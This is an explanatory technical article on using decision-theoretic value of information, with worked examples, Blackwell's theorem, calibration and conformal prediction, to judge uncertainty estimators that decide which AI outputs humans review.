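# Value of information as a criterion for AI uncertainty estimates in oversight

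## What is the value of information, and how does it apply to checking AI outputs?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing, compared with choosing straight away. It depends on the decision as well as the information. A weather forecast may be worth a good deal to a farmer deciding when to cut hay, but nothing to someone who will stay indoors regardless.

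People who oversee AI systems make many decisions of this kind. A language model may answer thousands of customer questions a day, too many for anyone to read, and some of the answers will be wrong. An overseer can accept an output or have a person check it before anyone uses it, which takes time or money. To decide, overseers often rely on an uncertainty estimator, which is any method that scores how likely an AI output is to be wrong. Researchers usually compare these methods by statistical measures of how well the scores match or rank the errors. The value of information instead measures how much a score reduces losses by changing which outputs a person reviews.

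### The decision to accept or review

Decision theory starts from a loss, a number for how bad the result of an action is once the truth is out. Before the truth is out, the decision maker can only work with the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. (Many authors write of utility, where higher is better. For someone indifferent to risk this changes the sign and nothing else.)

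Suppose 10% of the outputs in a stream of AI outputs are wrong. Accepting a wrong output costs 20 units, which could be dollars or minutes of repair work, and accepting a correct one costs nothing. Reviewing an output costs 3 units and fixes any error in it.

| Policy | Loss on a correct output | Loss on a wrong output | Expected loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 20 | 2 |
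| Review everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Review only the wrong outputs | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

An overseer who knows only the overall error rate should accept everything, because 2 is less than 3. The third policy is far better than the other two, but it requires knowledge that the overseer lacks.

The same figures give a rule for a single output. If the chance that it is wrong is *p*, accepting it has an expected loss of 20*p* and reviewing it costs 3, so review has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 3/20, or 15%. This review threshold depends only on the two costs, so it can vary widely between uses of the same AI system. At the same review cost, the threshold drops to 1% if an accepted error costs 300, and if an accepted error costs 2, no output is worth reviewing, even one that is certainly wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, connect a similar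 cut-off, the current practice of letting a model answer only above some level of confidence, to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970.

### Perfect and imperfect information

The gap between the best policy without knowledge and the best policy with full knowledge is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, who used the method to find which new data would most sharpen estimates of HIV prevalence, write it for a choice among a fixed set of actions in a form equivalent to this:

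$$\text{EVPI} = \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}\big[\min_d L(d,\theta)\big]$$

Here *d* is the action, *θ* is the unknown truth and *L* is the loss. The first term is the lowest average loss the decision maker can achieve by choosing one action without knowing *θ*. The second is the average loss if they learn *θ* first and then choose the best action for it. In the example the first term is 2 and the second is 0.3, so the EVPI is 1.7 per output, or 1,700 units over a thousand outputs. The EVPI is less than 2 because fixing each wrong output still adds a loss of 3, even when the decision maker knows exactly which outputs are wrong.

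No estimator tells the overseer the truth outright. It supplies a signal that is right more often than chance. For signals like this the measure is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

$$\text{EVSI}(y) = \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)\mid y]\big]$$

The signal is *y*. The decision maker sees it, revises the probabilities, picks the best action under the revised probabilities, and then averages over the signals that might have come up. The word "sample" survives from statistics, where the signal is usually a batch of data that someone could pay to collect, but the formula holds for any signal. With a score *s* from an uncertainty estimator in the place of *y*, and the costs of the example, it becomes

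$$\min(20p,\ 3) - \mathbb{E}_s\big[\min(20\,p(s),\ 3)\big]$$

where *p* is the overall error rate and *p(s)* is the share of wrong outputs among those that receive the score *s*. This quantity, the EVSI of an estimator's score for a stated decision with stated costs, is the estimator's decision value.

Suppose a score flags one output in five. Of the flagged outputs, 40% are wrong, and of the rest, 2.5% are wrong, which gives the overall error rate of 10%. The flagged outputs' error rate is above the review threshold, so the overseer reviews them at a cost of 3 each. The error rate of the rest is below the threshold, so the overseer accepts them, at an expected loss of 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 each. The average cost over all outputs is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, compared with 2 without the score. The score's decision value is therefore 1.0 per output, out of a possible 1.7.

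The EVSI of any signal is at least zero, because a decision maker who knows what the signal means can ignore it and act as before. It also cannot exceed the EVPI, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the upper bound on the expected gain from any new information. The EVPI is useful to calculate first because it requires only the error rate and the costs. In this example, an estimator that costs more than 1.7 per output to run is not worth using, however accurate it is.

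This ceiling, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), rises and then falls as the error rate increases. When 2% of outputs are wrong, accepting everything has an expected loss of 0.4, and perfect knowledge would cut that to 0.06, so the EVPI is 0.34. The EVPI peaks at 2.55 when 15% are wrong. It falls to 1.2 at 60%, where the overseer would otherwise review everything and perfect knowledge would only spare the reviews of the correct 40%. The peak is at the review threshold, where accepting everything and reviewing everything have the same expected loss and the overseer has the least basis for choosing between them.

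### Why information must be able to change the action

Both formulas calculate the difference in loss between the best choice without the information and the best choice with it. When the two choices are the same, the difference is 0.

A score could divide the outputs in the example into two halves, one with 6% errors and one with 14%. The score is informative, since the second half has more than twice the error rate of the first. But both rates are below the 15% threshold, so the overseer accepts everything, as it would without the score, and the decision value is 0. If the cost of a review falls from 3 to 2, the threshold drops to 10% and the overseer reviews the second half. This reduces the expected loss from 2 to 1.6, so the same score is now worth 0.4.

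The same effect occurs in engineering, sometimes in a less obvious form. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, work through a choice among three systems that protect against a hazard. The systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros, and the expected damage with each is 5.31, 0.84 and 0.12 million. The middle system is the best choice because it has the lowest total, 15.84 million. The strength of each system is uncertain, and Straub and colleagues calculate how much it would be worth to know each strength exactly. Knowing the strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing, because that system would cost more than 15.84 million even if it could never fail. Knowing the strength of the middle system, which the decision maker intends to build, is worth 81,000 euros. Knowing the strength of the cheapest system is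 worth the most, 459,000 euros, although the decision maker does not intend to build it. Its strength does not affect the damage under the current plan, but there is a 36% chance that learning it would change the plan, because the system may turn out strong enough to be the best choice.

Pieces of information can therefore be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values, as Straub and colleagues note. For the overseer of an AI system, a second score that repeats the first adds nothing. Two scores that each leave every output under the threshold are worth 0 separately, but together they may identify some outputs that belong above it.

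Jackson and colleagues credit the first detailed account of value of information to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. The book aimed to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of sampling, which covers how much data to buy before a decision and when to stop. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" uses the example of a construction company submitting a sealed bid for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. The company is unsure of its own building costs and does not know the lowest rival bid. Howard works out how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal that bid. Without this information, the company picks the single bid that gives the highest expected profit. If it learns the rival bid, it can bid just under it, or stay out if that price would not cover its expected costs. The most the company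 should pay is the difference between its expected profits with and without the clairvoyant.

Later authors have defined the value of information in different ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three definitions. The first, the expected gain in money, suits a risk-neutral decision maker. For people who care about risk, the paper gives the increase in expected utility, which it traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and the highest price worth paying for the information, which it traces to Howard. All three agree under risk neutrality if utility is measured in money. The arithmetic above assumes risk neutrality, which is reasonable for an organisation that checks many small outputs but less so where a single accepted error could ruin it.

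Some AI systems already seek information only when it could change their action. *LAVOIR* (2026) describes a model that routes incoming messages to teams and can ask the sender questions first. Given a vague message about a returned purchase, it asks about the seller and then about the problem. It skips three other questions because no answer would change which team gets the message, then picks the right team. Laya, the system it builds on, cannot ask questions. Its recommended setting passes a case to a person when confidence is below 0.85, and its confidence on this message was 0.12, so a person would have had to handle it.

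### The score and the review

Information is used at two points in checking AI outputs. First, an overseer uses the uncertainty score to choose which outputs to review. Then, if an output is reviewed, the review provides information about whether it is wrong, which the overseer uses to decide whether to release, correct or discard it.

In the example, reviewing an output with a 40% chance of error avoids an expected loss of 8 and costs 3, a net gain of 5. Reviewing an output with a 2.5% chance of error avoids an expected loss of 0.5 and also costs 3, a net loss of 2.5. Jackson and colleagues call this difference, the value of the information minus the cost of getting it, the expected net benefit of sampling. The score is valuable only because it directs reviews to outputs where the net gain is positive. If a reviewer could find errors but could not correct or withdraw the output, reviews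 would save nothing, and even a flawless score would have a decision value of 0. Reviewers who miss some errors also lower the score's value, but by less.

The value of reviewing an output depends on more than its chance of being wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a review's priority should also depend on the impact of an error, whether an intervention can help, and the resources the review takes. Lin and colleagues make a related point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. Two runs of an agent may be equally likely to fail, but opening the wrong file is easy to undo and sending an email to the wrong person may not be. They decide when to step in using the "intervention advantage", which is the expected utility if the overseer intervenes now minus the expected utility if the agent carries on, and they relate it to Howard's value of information.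 The base example leaves out these differences by assuming that every error does the same harm and every review has the same power to fix it. Under those assumptions, only the chance of error varies between outputs, so a single threshold on that chance is enough.

In an application to peer review, *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) uses an uncertainty score to choose what humans check, and their judgments supply the information. A language model first assesses a scientific paper on ten aspects, including originality, experimental design and the rigour of the evidence. Because human effort is scarce, a selection rule assigns human review to the aspects where the model's remaining uncertainty is highest. The prediction of the paper's average reviewer score then combines the human judgments on those aspects with the model's assessments.

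### Where the scores come from

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, sort the scores for language models into four families.

The first uses token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer, and a low sum suggests uncertainty. Length alone lowers the sum, so many methods use the average per token instead.

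A second family measures agreement between repeated samples. The overseer's software asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers match. Since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, the better-known methods compare meanings. One of these, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Lin and colleagues report that about ten samples are usual, so the score can take several times as much computation as the answer itself.

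Stated confidence takes less computation: the user asks the model how sure it is, and the model replies with a number or a phrase. Kang and colleagues classify this as a self-checking method, along with prompts that ask the model to judge whether its own answer is true. It works with any model that returns text, including commercial models that provide only text.

Other methods examine the model's internal state. Many of them are probes, which are small classifiers that developers train to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. A probe adds almost no computation when the model runs, but developers need access to the activations and must first collect labelled examples.

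Many of these scores are not probabilities of error, so an average log-probability of −0.8 or an entropy of 1.3 cannot be compared directly with a 15% threshold. Someone first has to take a set of outputs whose correctness is known and calculate what fraction of those with each score are wrong. That fraction is the *p(s)* in the formula for decision value.

### How researchers usually grade the scores

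Four terms recur in the evaluation of uncertainty estimators.

An estimator is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the outputs it gives a 10% chance of error, 10% are wrong.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities of error are from actual error rates. The evaluator groups outputs with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the actual share of errors, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the average stated probability in a group is 20% and 30% of its outputs are wrong, the group has a gap of 10 percentage points.

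The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it also works for scores that are not probabilities.

A proper scoring rule compares each stated probability with the outcome and scores it so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of error and the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. Lower scores are better, and a stated 10% scores 0.01 if the output is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty grows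 without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in something false.

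## How can the value of information rank uncertainty estimators?

An overseer choosing between several uncertainty estimators can calculate the decision value of each and pick the one with the highest. This ranking depends on the overseer's costs, so someone with different costs may need a different one. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that gives the exact condition under which one signal is at least as good as another for everybody.

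### Decision value and efficiency

An estimator's decision value, the expected loss that its score saves, can be written for any costs. Let *h* be the loss from accepting a wrong output and *c* the cost of a review, with *p* and *p(s)* again the error rates overall and at score *s*. Then

$$V = \min(hp,\ c) - \mathbb{E}_s\big[\min(h\,p(s),\ c)\big]$$

The estimator's efficiency is this value divided by the EVPI, the saving from perfect knowledge. At an efficiency of 0 the score saves nothing, and at 1 it saves as much as knowing which outputs are wrong. Efficiency is undefined when the EVPI is 0, as when an accepted error costs less than a review.

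Meteorologists call the same ratio "potential economic value". *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes a user who can pay for protection against bad weather or risk a larger loss. The user does best by paying whenever the forecast probability is above the cost of protection divided by the loss, which is the same rule as the review threshold in oversight. The guide measures the user's saving on a scale where 0 is the result of the best strategy based only on how often the event happens, and 1 would be the result of always knowing the weather in advance.

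Efficiency is convenient for comparing estimators across tasks, but it can make a small saving look large. At the base example's costs, the EVPI is only 0.34 per output when 2% of outputs are wrong, so an estimator with 90% efficiency would save about 0.31 per output. On a stream with 10% errors, an estimator with 60% efficiency saves more than three times as much. An overseer deciding how much to pay for an estimator therefore needs the decision value. Straub and colleagues consider it an advantage of information value over other sensitivity measures that it gives an amount in euros as well as a ranking.

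### Four calibrated estimators

The base example has 10% errors, a loss of 20 for each accepted error and a review cost of 3, so the review threshold is 15%. Two of the estimators below, A and C, are the scores from the earlier calculations, and B and D are new. All four are calibrated, so the overseer can act on each stated probability as it stands. (With a miscalibrated score, the overseer would first have to work out the true error rate behind each stated one.)

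| Estimator | Stated probability of error | Share reviewed | Expected loss | Decision value | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for a fifth of outputs, 2.5% for the rest | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 59% |
| B | 10% for every output | 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 6% for half of outputs, 14% for the other half | 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 100% for 5% of outputs, about 5.3% for the rest | 5% | 1.15 | 0.85 | 50% |

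Estimator B is calibrated but has no value here. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes an equivalent case, a weather forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day. These forecasts are calibrated, but anyone who already knows that frequency learns nothing from them. Estimator C is informative, but it also has no value here because both of its scores are below the threshold.

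The comparison between A and D is closer. Ten of every hundred outputs are wrong. Estimator A sends eight of these to review, along with twelve correct outputs. Estimator D sends only five of the wrong outputs and no correct ones. Using A instead of D catches three more errors per hundred outputs, which saves 60, and requires fifteen more reviews, which cost 45. The net gain is 15 per hundred outputs, which is A's lead of 0.15 per output.

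### Measuring decision value on a sample

In practice, an overseer must estimate decision value from a sample of outputs whose correctness is known. The sample should include outputs with both low and high scores, because errors among accepted outputs count toward the loss. The calculation has five steps.

1. State the cost of a review and the loss from an accepted error, in the same units.
2. Split the sample at random. On one part, find the review rule with the lowest average loss. For a score that runs from low to high risk, this can be a single cut-off.
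3. Apply the rule to the other part without changing it, and work out the average loss there.
4. On that same part, work out the average loss of the best policy that ignores the score, either accepting everything or reviewing everything, having chosen between them on the first part. Subtract the loss with the score from this baseline.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference, for example by drawing many resamples of the test outputs with replacement and repeating steps 3 and 4 on each.

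The split matters because a flexible rule can fit chance patterns in the sample. For example, the log-probability of a long answer is almost unique to that answer. If the score had nothing to do with correctness, a rule that memorised which log-probabilities belonged to wrong answers would still reach the full EVPI of 1.7 on the outputs used to fit it, but it would save nothing on new outputs.

Splitting the sample leaves fewer outputs for fitting the rule and for measuring it. Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss. The evaluator divides the sample into several parts, fits the rule on all but one, measures it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026), which estimates how much a human judgment would improve a model's decisions, uses cross-fitting to estimate the probabilities given that judgment. It describes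 the result as a plug-in estimate, meaning that the formula uses estimated probabilities in place of the true ones, so errors in the probabilities carry over into the value.

The interval is often wide. Compared with accepting every output, reviewing a wrong output saves 17, reviewing a correct one loses 3, and accepting an output contributes 0. For estimator A, these amounts average 1.0, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. On 1,000 test outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3, which is enough to show that A is worth having.

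Testing on 1,000 outputs may not be enough to establish that A is better than D. An evaluator should run both on the same outputs and take the difference for each output, because this cancels much of the chance variation. Suppose A flags every output that D flags. The average difference is 0.15, and its 95% interval on 1,000 outputs runs from about −0.04 to 0.34. The evaluator would need roughly 1,700 outputs for a 95% interval centred on 0.15 to exclude zero.

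The EVSI cannot be negative, but a measured value can, because a rule fitted on too few outputs, or on outputs unlike the new ones, can misjudge what a score means. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, gives a driving example in which seeing more leads to a worse choice. A driver is considering moving into the next lane when a truck in that lane brakes. The chance that a car hidden behind the truck is cutting in is 15% overall, but 60% when the truck brakes. A driver who sees the braking but still uses the 15% figure changes lanes, with an expected loss of 0.02 over all occasions, while a driver who sees nothing stays in the lane and loses 0. If the driver used the 60% figure when the truck braked, seeing the braking could not increase the expected loss.

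Even a well-measured value describes only what the score can save under the fitted rule. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which defines the value of an AI signal by its best possible use, notes that people may misread a signal or give it too much or too little weight. The calculation above also assumes that reviewers have time for every output the rule selects, which a fixed review budget may not allow.

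### A change in costs can reverse the ranking

If a review costs 10 instead of 3, the review threshold rises to 50%. Estimator A's flagged outputs are wrong 40% of the time, so they are no longer worth reviewing, and A's decision value falls to 0. The outputs that D flags are certainly wrong, and reviewing each still saves 10. They make up 5% of the stream, so D is worth 0.5 per output, which is half of the possible saving. D now ranks above A, although A was better at a review cost of 3.

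| Cost of a review | Review threshold | EVPI | Value of A | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 30% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Estimators A and D are worth the same when a review costs 4. At lower review costs A is worth more, because finding most of the errors outweighs its false alarms, but at higher costs those false alarms lead to too many unnecessary reviews. At a review cost of 1, the overseer would review everything by default, so a score is useful only if it identifies outputs safe enough to skip. A does this because only 2.5% of its unflagged outputs are wrong. For D the rate is 5.3%, just above the 5% threshold for skipping review, so D saves nothing.

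Both estimators, the AI system and its errors are the same in every row of the table. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson uses the cost-loss model to examine the same effect in weather forecasting, where the benefit of a forecast varies between users. A developer who publishes a single ranking of estimators by decision value has therefore ranked them for one ratio of costs. When the costs are unknown, an evaluator can average over a range of plausible ones, as *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes.

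### Blackwell's theorem

Some comparisons don't depend on the cost. In the table, C is worth no more than A or D for any decision about these outputs, including decisions with more than two options, because someone who has A's scores can produce scores just like C's by adding noise.

An overseer with A can assign the label "14%" to a random selection of about 77% of the outputs that A flags and about 43% of those it does not flag, and the label "6%" to the rest. Half of all outputs then carry the label "14%", and 14% of these are wrong. In the other half, 6% are wrong. These labels have the same statistical relation to the errors as C's scores, though they may fall on different outputs. The overseer could always act on these labels instead of A's flags, so having A cannot be worse than having C.

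Statisticians call a signal made by randomly relabelling another signal a garbling of it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition of "more informative" from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman that refers only to decisions. One signal is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it can achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other can. A signal is more informative in this sense than any garbling of it. Blackwell proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world, where if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, randomly relabelling the first could produce the second.

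Whether an AI output is wrong or correct is a problem with two states, so the 1951 result covers it. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the equivalence to signals with any number of possible values, following results by Sherman and Stein for finite cases. It also showed that with two states, signals can be compared using only the rates of two kinds of error. In review, these errors are sending a correct output to a reviewer and accepting a wrong one. One estimator is at least as good as another for everyone if, for any rate of unnecessary reviews, it can keep the rate of missed errors at least as low.

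For calibrated scores there is a direct test. Let *t* be a review threshold, and define

$$S(t) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max(t - p(s),\ 0)\big]$$

which is the average amount by which the scores fall below *t*, counting scores above *t* as 0. With *t* equal to *c/h*, the lowest expected loss with the score is *h*(*t* − *S*(*t*)). The difference in decision value between two estimators is then *h* times the difference between their values of *S* at the threshold. One estimator is more informative in Blackwell's sense exactly when its *S* is at least as high as the other's at every threshold from 0 to 1.

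Checking two-option decisions is enough even if an overseer has more options, such as a quick check, a full review or discarding the output. On a graph of expected loss against the probability of error, each option is a straight line. The decision maker chooses the option with the lowest line at each probability, so the lowest expected loss forms a chain of straight segments that bends downwards at each switch between options. Each bend has the same form as the bend in a two-option decision at some threshold. Subtracting the bends leaves a straight line, which gives the same average for any two calibrated estimators because their scores have the same mean, the overall error rate. An estimator that does at least as well at every threshold therefore does at least as well in the larger decision. Blackwell used this decomposition in his 1951 proof and extended it to smooth curves by approximation.

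DeGroot and Fienberg adapted the theory to weather forecasters and called the better forecaster in such a pair "more refined". They also showed that when the scores take finitely many values, comparing the two forecasters at those values is enough. For A and D, the relevant scores are 5.3% and 40%. At a threshold of 5.3%, *S* is 0.022 for A and 0 for D. At 40%, it is 0.30 for A and 0.33 for D. Each estimator is ahead at one threshold, so neither is more informative than the other.

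Trying to garble one estimator into the other leads to the same conclusion. Mixing groups of outputs averages their error rates, so no relabelling of A's scores can produce a group with an error rate above 40%, but estimator D has a group with an error rate of 100%. Likewise, no relabelling of D's scores can produce a group with an error rate below 5.3%, but A has one with 2.5%.

DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, applied this comparison to human experts and to expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the period. He argued that putting numbers on uncertainty is pointless unless somebody will use them to make decisions. He also noted that many experts cannot be ranked against each other, because the comparison must hold for every decision. Perfect knowledge ranks highest and a constant forecast of the base rate ranks lowest, but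 many pairs between them, like A and D, have no order.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which studies people learning to make judgments with an AI's help, holds that when neither set of judgments dominates the other, they can be ranked only within a given context. An evaluator who wants a single ranking may see this as a defect, but the paper treats it as correct. In its example of medical classification, the relative value of two sets of judgments can change with the probability at which a doctor would intervene. The table of review costs supports this view, because any single ranking of A and D would be wrong for overseers on one side of a review cost of 4.

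The lack of a universal ranking often matters less to a particular overseer. An overseer who knows that a review costs between 2 and 3.5 can choose A, because A is better throughout that range. The Blackwell order would matter more to a company that supplies one estimator to many customers with different review costs.

### How much better one estimator is

The Blackwell order also doesn't measure how much more informative one predictor is than another. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines an "informativeness gap" as the largest advantage in expected payoff that one predictor has over another in any decision problem. To keep the gap finite, the paper considers only problems in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. For calibrated predictors, the gap is twice the largest difference between their values of *S*,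 so it is 0 exactly when the other predictor is at least as informative.

The gap between two estimators depends on which one is compared with the other, so an evaluator has to calculate it in both directions. Estimator D's gap over A is 0.06, and A's gap over D is about 0.044. In the review example, where an accepted error costs 20, D's greatest lead is 0.6 per output, when a review costs 8. A's greatest lead is about 0.44, when a review costs about 1.05. These leads are the most that someone who doesn't know the costs could lose per output by picking the wrong estimator. D's larger lead does not imply that D is the better choice, since the costs that favour D may be unlikely.

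Feng and colleagues also tested how often real forecasters can't be ranked. They asked four language models for probabilities of weather and Bitcoin events and calculated the informativeness gaps between them, using a version of the measure that covers miscalibrated forecasts taken at face value. In most comparisons, one forecaster was at least as good as the other for every decision, within a very small tolerance. They then examined one pair that the Brier score and the ECE ranked differently and another that was nearly tied on both. The informativeness gap separated the forecasters more clearly in both pairs. Pairs like A and D may therefore be less common in practice than the theory allows, though four models on two kinds of event is a narrow test.

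### Using two estimators together

A ranking of single estimators does not determine which pair would work best. DeGroot gives an extreme case with two experts who only state probabilities of 25% or 75%. Each is calibrated, and neither is very precise. But the event happens exactly when their statements agree, so anyone who hears both can predict it perfectly. Hearing a second expert can help even when the first is more refined, because refinement depends only on how each expert's predictions relate to the outcomes, not on how the two experts' predictions relate to each other.

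The joint value of A and D depends on which errors they flag. If A also flags every output that D flags, the other outputs A flags still have an error rate of 20%, above the base example's 15% threshold. The overseer therefore reviews the same outputs as with A alone, and the pair is worth 1.0. If D instead flags every error that A misses, the overseer reviews 22% of outputs, catches all the errors and saves 1.34.

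An overseer who already uses A should therefore value D at what it adds, between 0 and 0.34 here, rather than at the 0.85 it is worth alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of this kind, the value a signal adds to the information already contained in someone's decisions. The evaluator can use it to measure what an AI prediction adds to human decisions or what human decisions add to AI predictions. The value of all available signals together is the upper limit.

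### Prediction sets and coverage guarantees

Some methods express uncertainty as a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Conformal prediction is the best known. A doctor who sends a model a photograph of a skin condition might receive the set "melanoma or psoriasis", with a guarantee that such sets contain the true condition at least 95% of the time.

In the common version, a developer sets aside labelled cases and scores how poorly each true label fits the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. The developer then finds a cut-off that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works, but it requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make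 no statistical difference.

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the value of such a prediction set to the person who receives it. They use the same subtraction as for decision value and assume an ideal decision maker. Given a calibrated probability and no other relevant information, an ideal decision maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss at that probability. But a prediction set does not indicate which of its members are more likely, so a person can use it in several ways.

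Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with three conditions that have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The model returns a set containing only the two rarer ones, with 95% coverage. A reader who takes the set as a statement about which conditions are possible might divide the 95% between them in proportion to their priors, which gives about 63% and 32%. A reader who divides the probability equally gets 50% for each. If treating the rarest condition is worthwhile above a probability of 40%, only the second reader would treat it.

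The ideal user instead knows how often each condition occurs among past cases with this exact set, and uses those frequencies. This gives the highest value anyone can obtain from the sets alone, but Hullman and colleagues warn that estimates of this value are prone to overfitting as the number of labels grows. Ten labels allow 1,023 non-empty sets, so most samples would contain few examples of each. The researchers also find that a person who follows one of the simpler strategies may do better or worse than someone with no set.

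We learn little about value from a coverage guarantee, as the base example can show. Suppose each AI output can be labeled "correct" or "wrong", and the required coverage is 90%.

| Prediction set | Coverage | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" for every output | 90% | 0 |
| Both labels for every output | 100% | 0 |
| Both labels for outputs that A flags, "correct" for the rest | 98% | 1.0 |

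All three methods meet the guarantee. Two assign every output the same set, so they give no reason to review one output over another. Higher coverage does not help, since the method with 100% coverage has no value.

One strategy does have a strong justification. Hullman and colleagues report a result by Kiyani and co-authors that a cautious person who knows only the set and its coverage should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. In the review example, this means reviewing any output whose set includes "wrong", because accepting it could lead to a loss of 20, while reviewing it leads to a loss of 3. With sets based on A, the rule obtains the full value of 1.0. If the sets instead come from C and include both labels for the half of outputs with 14% errors, coverage is 97%, but the rule reviews that whole half. Its expected loss is then 2.1, compared with 2 for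 accepting everything, so sets used this way are worth −0.1 to an overseer who cares about average loss.

Hullman and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction researchers prioritise coverage over properties that may matter more to decision-makers, such as low decision loss or informative set sizes. Developers usually fix the coverage and then make the sets as useful as possible. The paper suggests that they could instead require a minimum usefulness and then maximise coverage. It also emphasises that the coverage guarantee is an average over cases. Coverage can be well above 95% for some kinds of patient and well below it for others, so a doctor would be mistaken to read the figure as the probability for a particular patient.

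Prediction sets may still be useful. People do not always use probabilities well either, and a short list may remind a doctor of a condition that a single prediction would have left out. But the measured differences between formats are small. In an image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues, prediction sets improved accuracy over a plain list of the model's top guesses by at most 4 percentage points, on images unlike the training data.

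## What does calibration guarantee, and what does it leave out?

Estimators A to D are all calibrated, but real estimators often are not, and researchers have developed many methods for correcting them. Calibration guarantees only that someone who sees the probability and nothing else can do no better than to act as if it were true.

### The guarantee

Let *s* be the stated probability that an output is wrong. The score is calibrated when

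$$P(\text{wrong} \mid s) = s$$

for every value of *s* that the estimator gives. Take all the outputs with one such value. A share *s* of them are wrong, so accepting them costs *hs* each on average, and reviewing them costs *c* each. An overseer who treats *s* as the true probability compares these same two numbers and picks the action with the lower one. No other rule that uses only the score can do better for this group of outputs, or for any other group, so none can do better overall.

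Conversely, a score that every overseer can trust, whatever their error threshold, must be calibrated. If outputs with a stated 12% chance of error are wrong 40% of the time, any overseer with a threshold between 12% and 40% will take the worse action by trusting the score. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) express this equivalence through "swap regret", the most that a decision maker could gain in hindsight by replacing one action with another wherever they took it. Predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone has swap regret in any decision.

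Calibration also lets people forecast their losses. With estimator A, the overseer can use the scores and costs to calculate an expected loss of 1.0 per output before learning which outputs are wrong. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that this matters when people learn outcomes late or never, as in a hospital that cannot follow up every patient.

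### Two miscalibrated versions of estimator A

Estimator A flags a fifth of outputs. Of the flagged outputs, 40% are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Suppose two other estimators flag the same outputs but give the wrong probabilities of error. A-low gives 12% for flagged outputs and 1% for the rest, while A-wide gives 90% and 0.1%. The table uses the base costs of 20 for an accepted error and 3 for a review.

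| Estimator | Stated probabilities | ECE | Share reviewed at face value | Value at face value | Value after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% and 2.5% | 0 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A-low | 12% and 1% | 0.068 | 0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| A-wide | 90% and 0.1% | 0.119 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A-low has the smaller calibration error of the two miscalibrated versions, but both of its probabilities are below the 15% threshold, so an overseer who trusts them reviews nothing. A-wide's probabilities are too extreme in both directions, but they are still on the correct sides of the threshold, so the overseer reviews the same outputs as with A.

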